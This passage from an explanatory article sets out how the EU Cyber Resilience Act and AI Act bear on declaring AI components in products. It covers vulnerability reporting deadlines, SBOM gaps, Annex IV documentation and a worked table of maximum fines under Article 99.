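The Act already requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, a duty that began on 11 September 2026. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission Publishes Implementation Guidance* describes a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware, another within 72 hours and a final report later. If attackers exploited a flaw in a framework for building LLM applications, a manufacturer with 40 products would have a day to work out which ones contain the framework and send the first notice. Trent argues that manufacturers therefore need a good inventory in practice well before the SBOM duty begins.

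Even a carefully prepared SBOM can miss code that came from an AI tool. Trent describes coding agents that copy a vulnerable function from an open-source library without adding the library to the project. The product then contains the flaw, but the SBOM doesn't list the library.

The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act both apply to a high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements. Under the amended AI Act, a system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer could then prepare one set of security evidence for both acts, but would still have to prepare the rest of the AI Act's documentation.

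### Does the law require a review or a threat model?

The laws described here require documents that overlap with architecture reviews and threat models, but none requires a company to hold an internal architecture review or to produce a threat model that names its AI components. The AI Act comes closest to requiring a declaration, because Annex IV requires details of third-party models and how they fit into the architecture. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring a threat model, but doesn't specifically require companies to identify which components are AI. HITRUST requires both an inventory of models and a threat register that names components, but only from organisations that want its certificate.

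A company would find it difficult to write the legal documents honestly after building the system, because Annex IV asks for the reasons behind design choices and for test reports signed by the people responsible. Three years later, the developer who chose the model may have left. Records from an architecture review would preserve the reasons for such choices.

Many applications fall outside these rules. The kitchen shop's assistant, for example, isn't a product the shop sells and probably isn't high-risk, so neither EU act would require its review form, data flow diagram or list of eight threats, even though a hostile email could expose a customer's address. Data protection law still applies to the address, but the shop's duty to declare the model comes from its own policy and any promises it has made to customers.

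### Fines for missing or false information

Article 99 of the AI Act, reproduced as amended in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII Penalties*, sets the maximum fines. Breaching a provider's duties or the rules on the written agreement with a model supplier can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can cost up to €7.5 million or 1% of that turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small, medium-sized and small mid-cap companies.

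| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum for breaching a provider's duties | Maximum for misleading an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recruiting firm | €4 million | €120,000 | €40,000 |
| Large company | €200 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Very large company | €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million |

For certain systems built on general-purpose models, the EU's AI Office can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with a formal request for information. For a company with an annual turnover of €200 million, that is about €27,000 a day.

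A false answer on an internal review form isn't itself an offence under these provisions. But if the legal department relies on the form when it replies to an authority, the company may unknowingly give incorrect information. Authorities must consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent, how far the company cooperated, and whether it reported the problem itself. A company that discovers an undeclared model and corrects its reply should therefore be treated more leniently than one that hides the model.

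No authority can yet have fined a company for leaving a model out of the AI Act's high-risk documentation or the Cyber Resilience Act's SBOM, because neither duty applies before December 2027. Member states must report their AI Act fines and any related court cases to the Commission every year. Those reports should eventually show whether authorities punish companies for undeclared AI components or treat the omissions as paperwork errors to correct.
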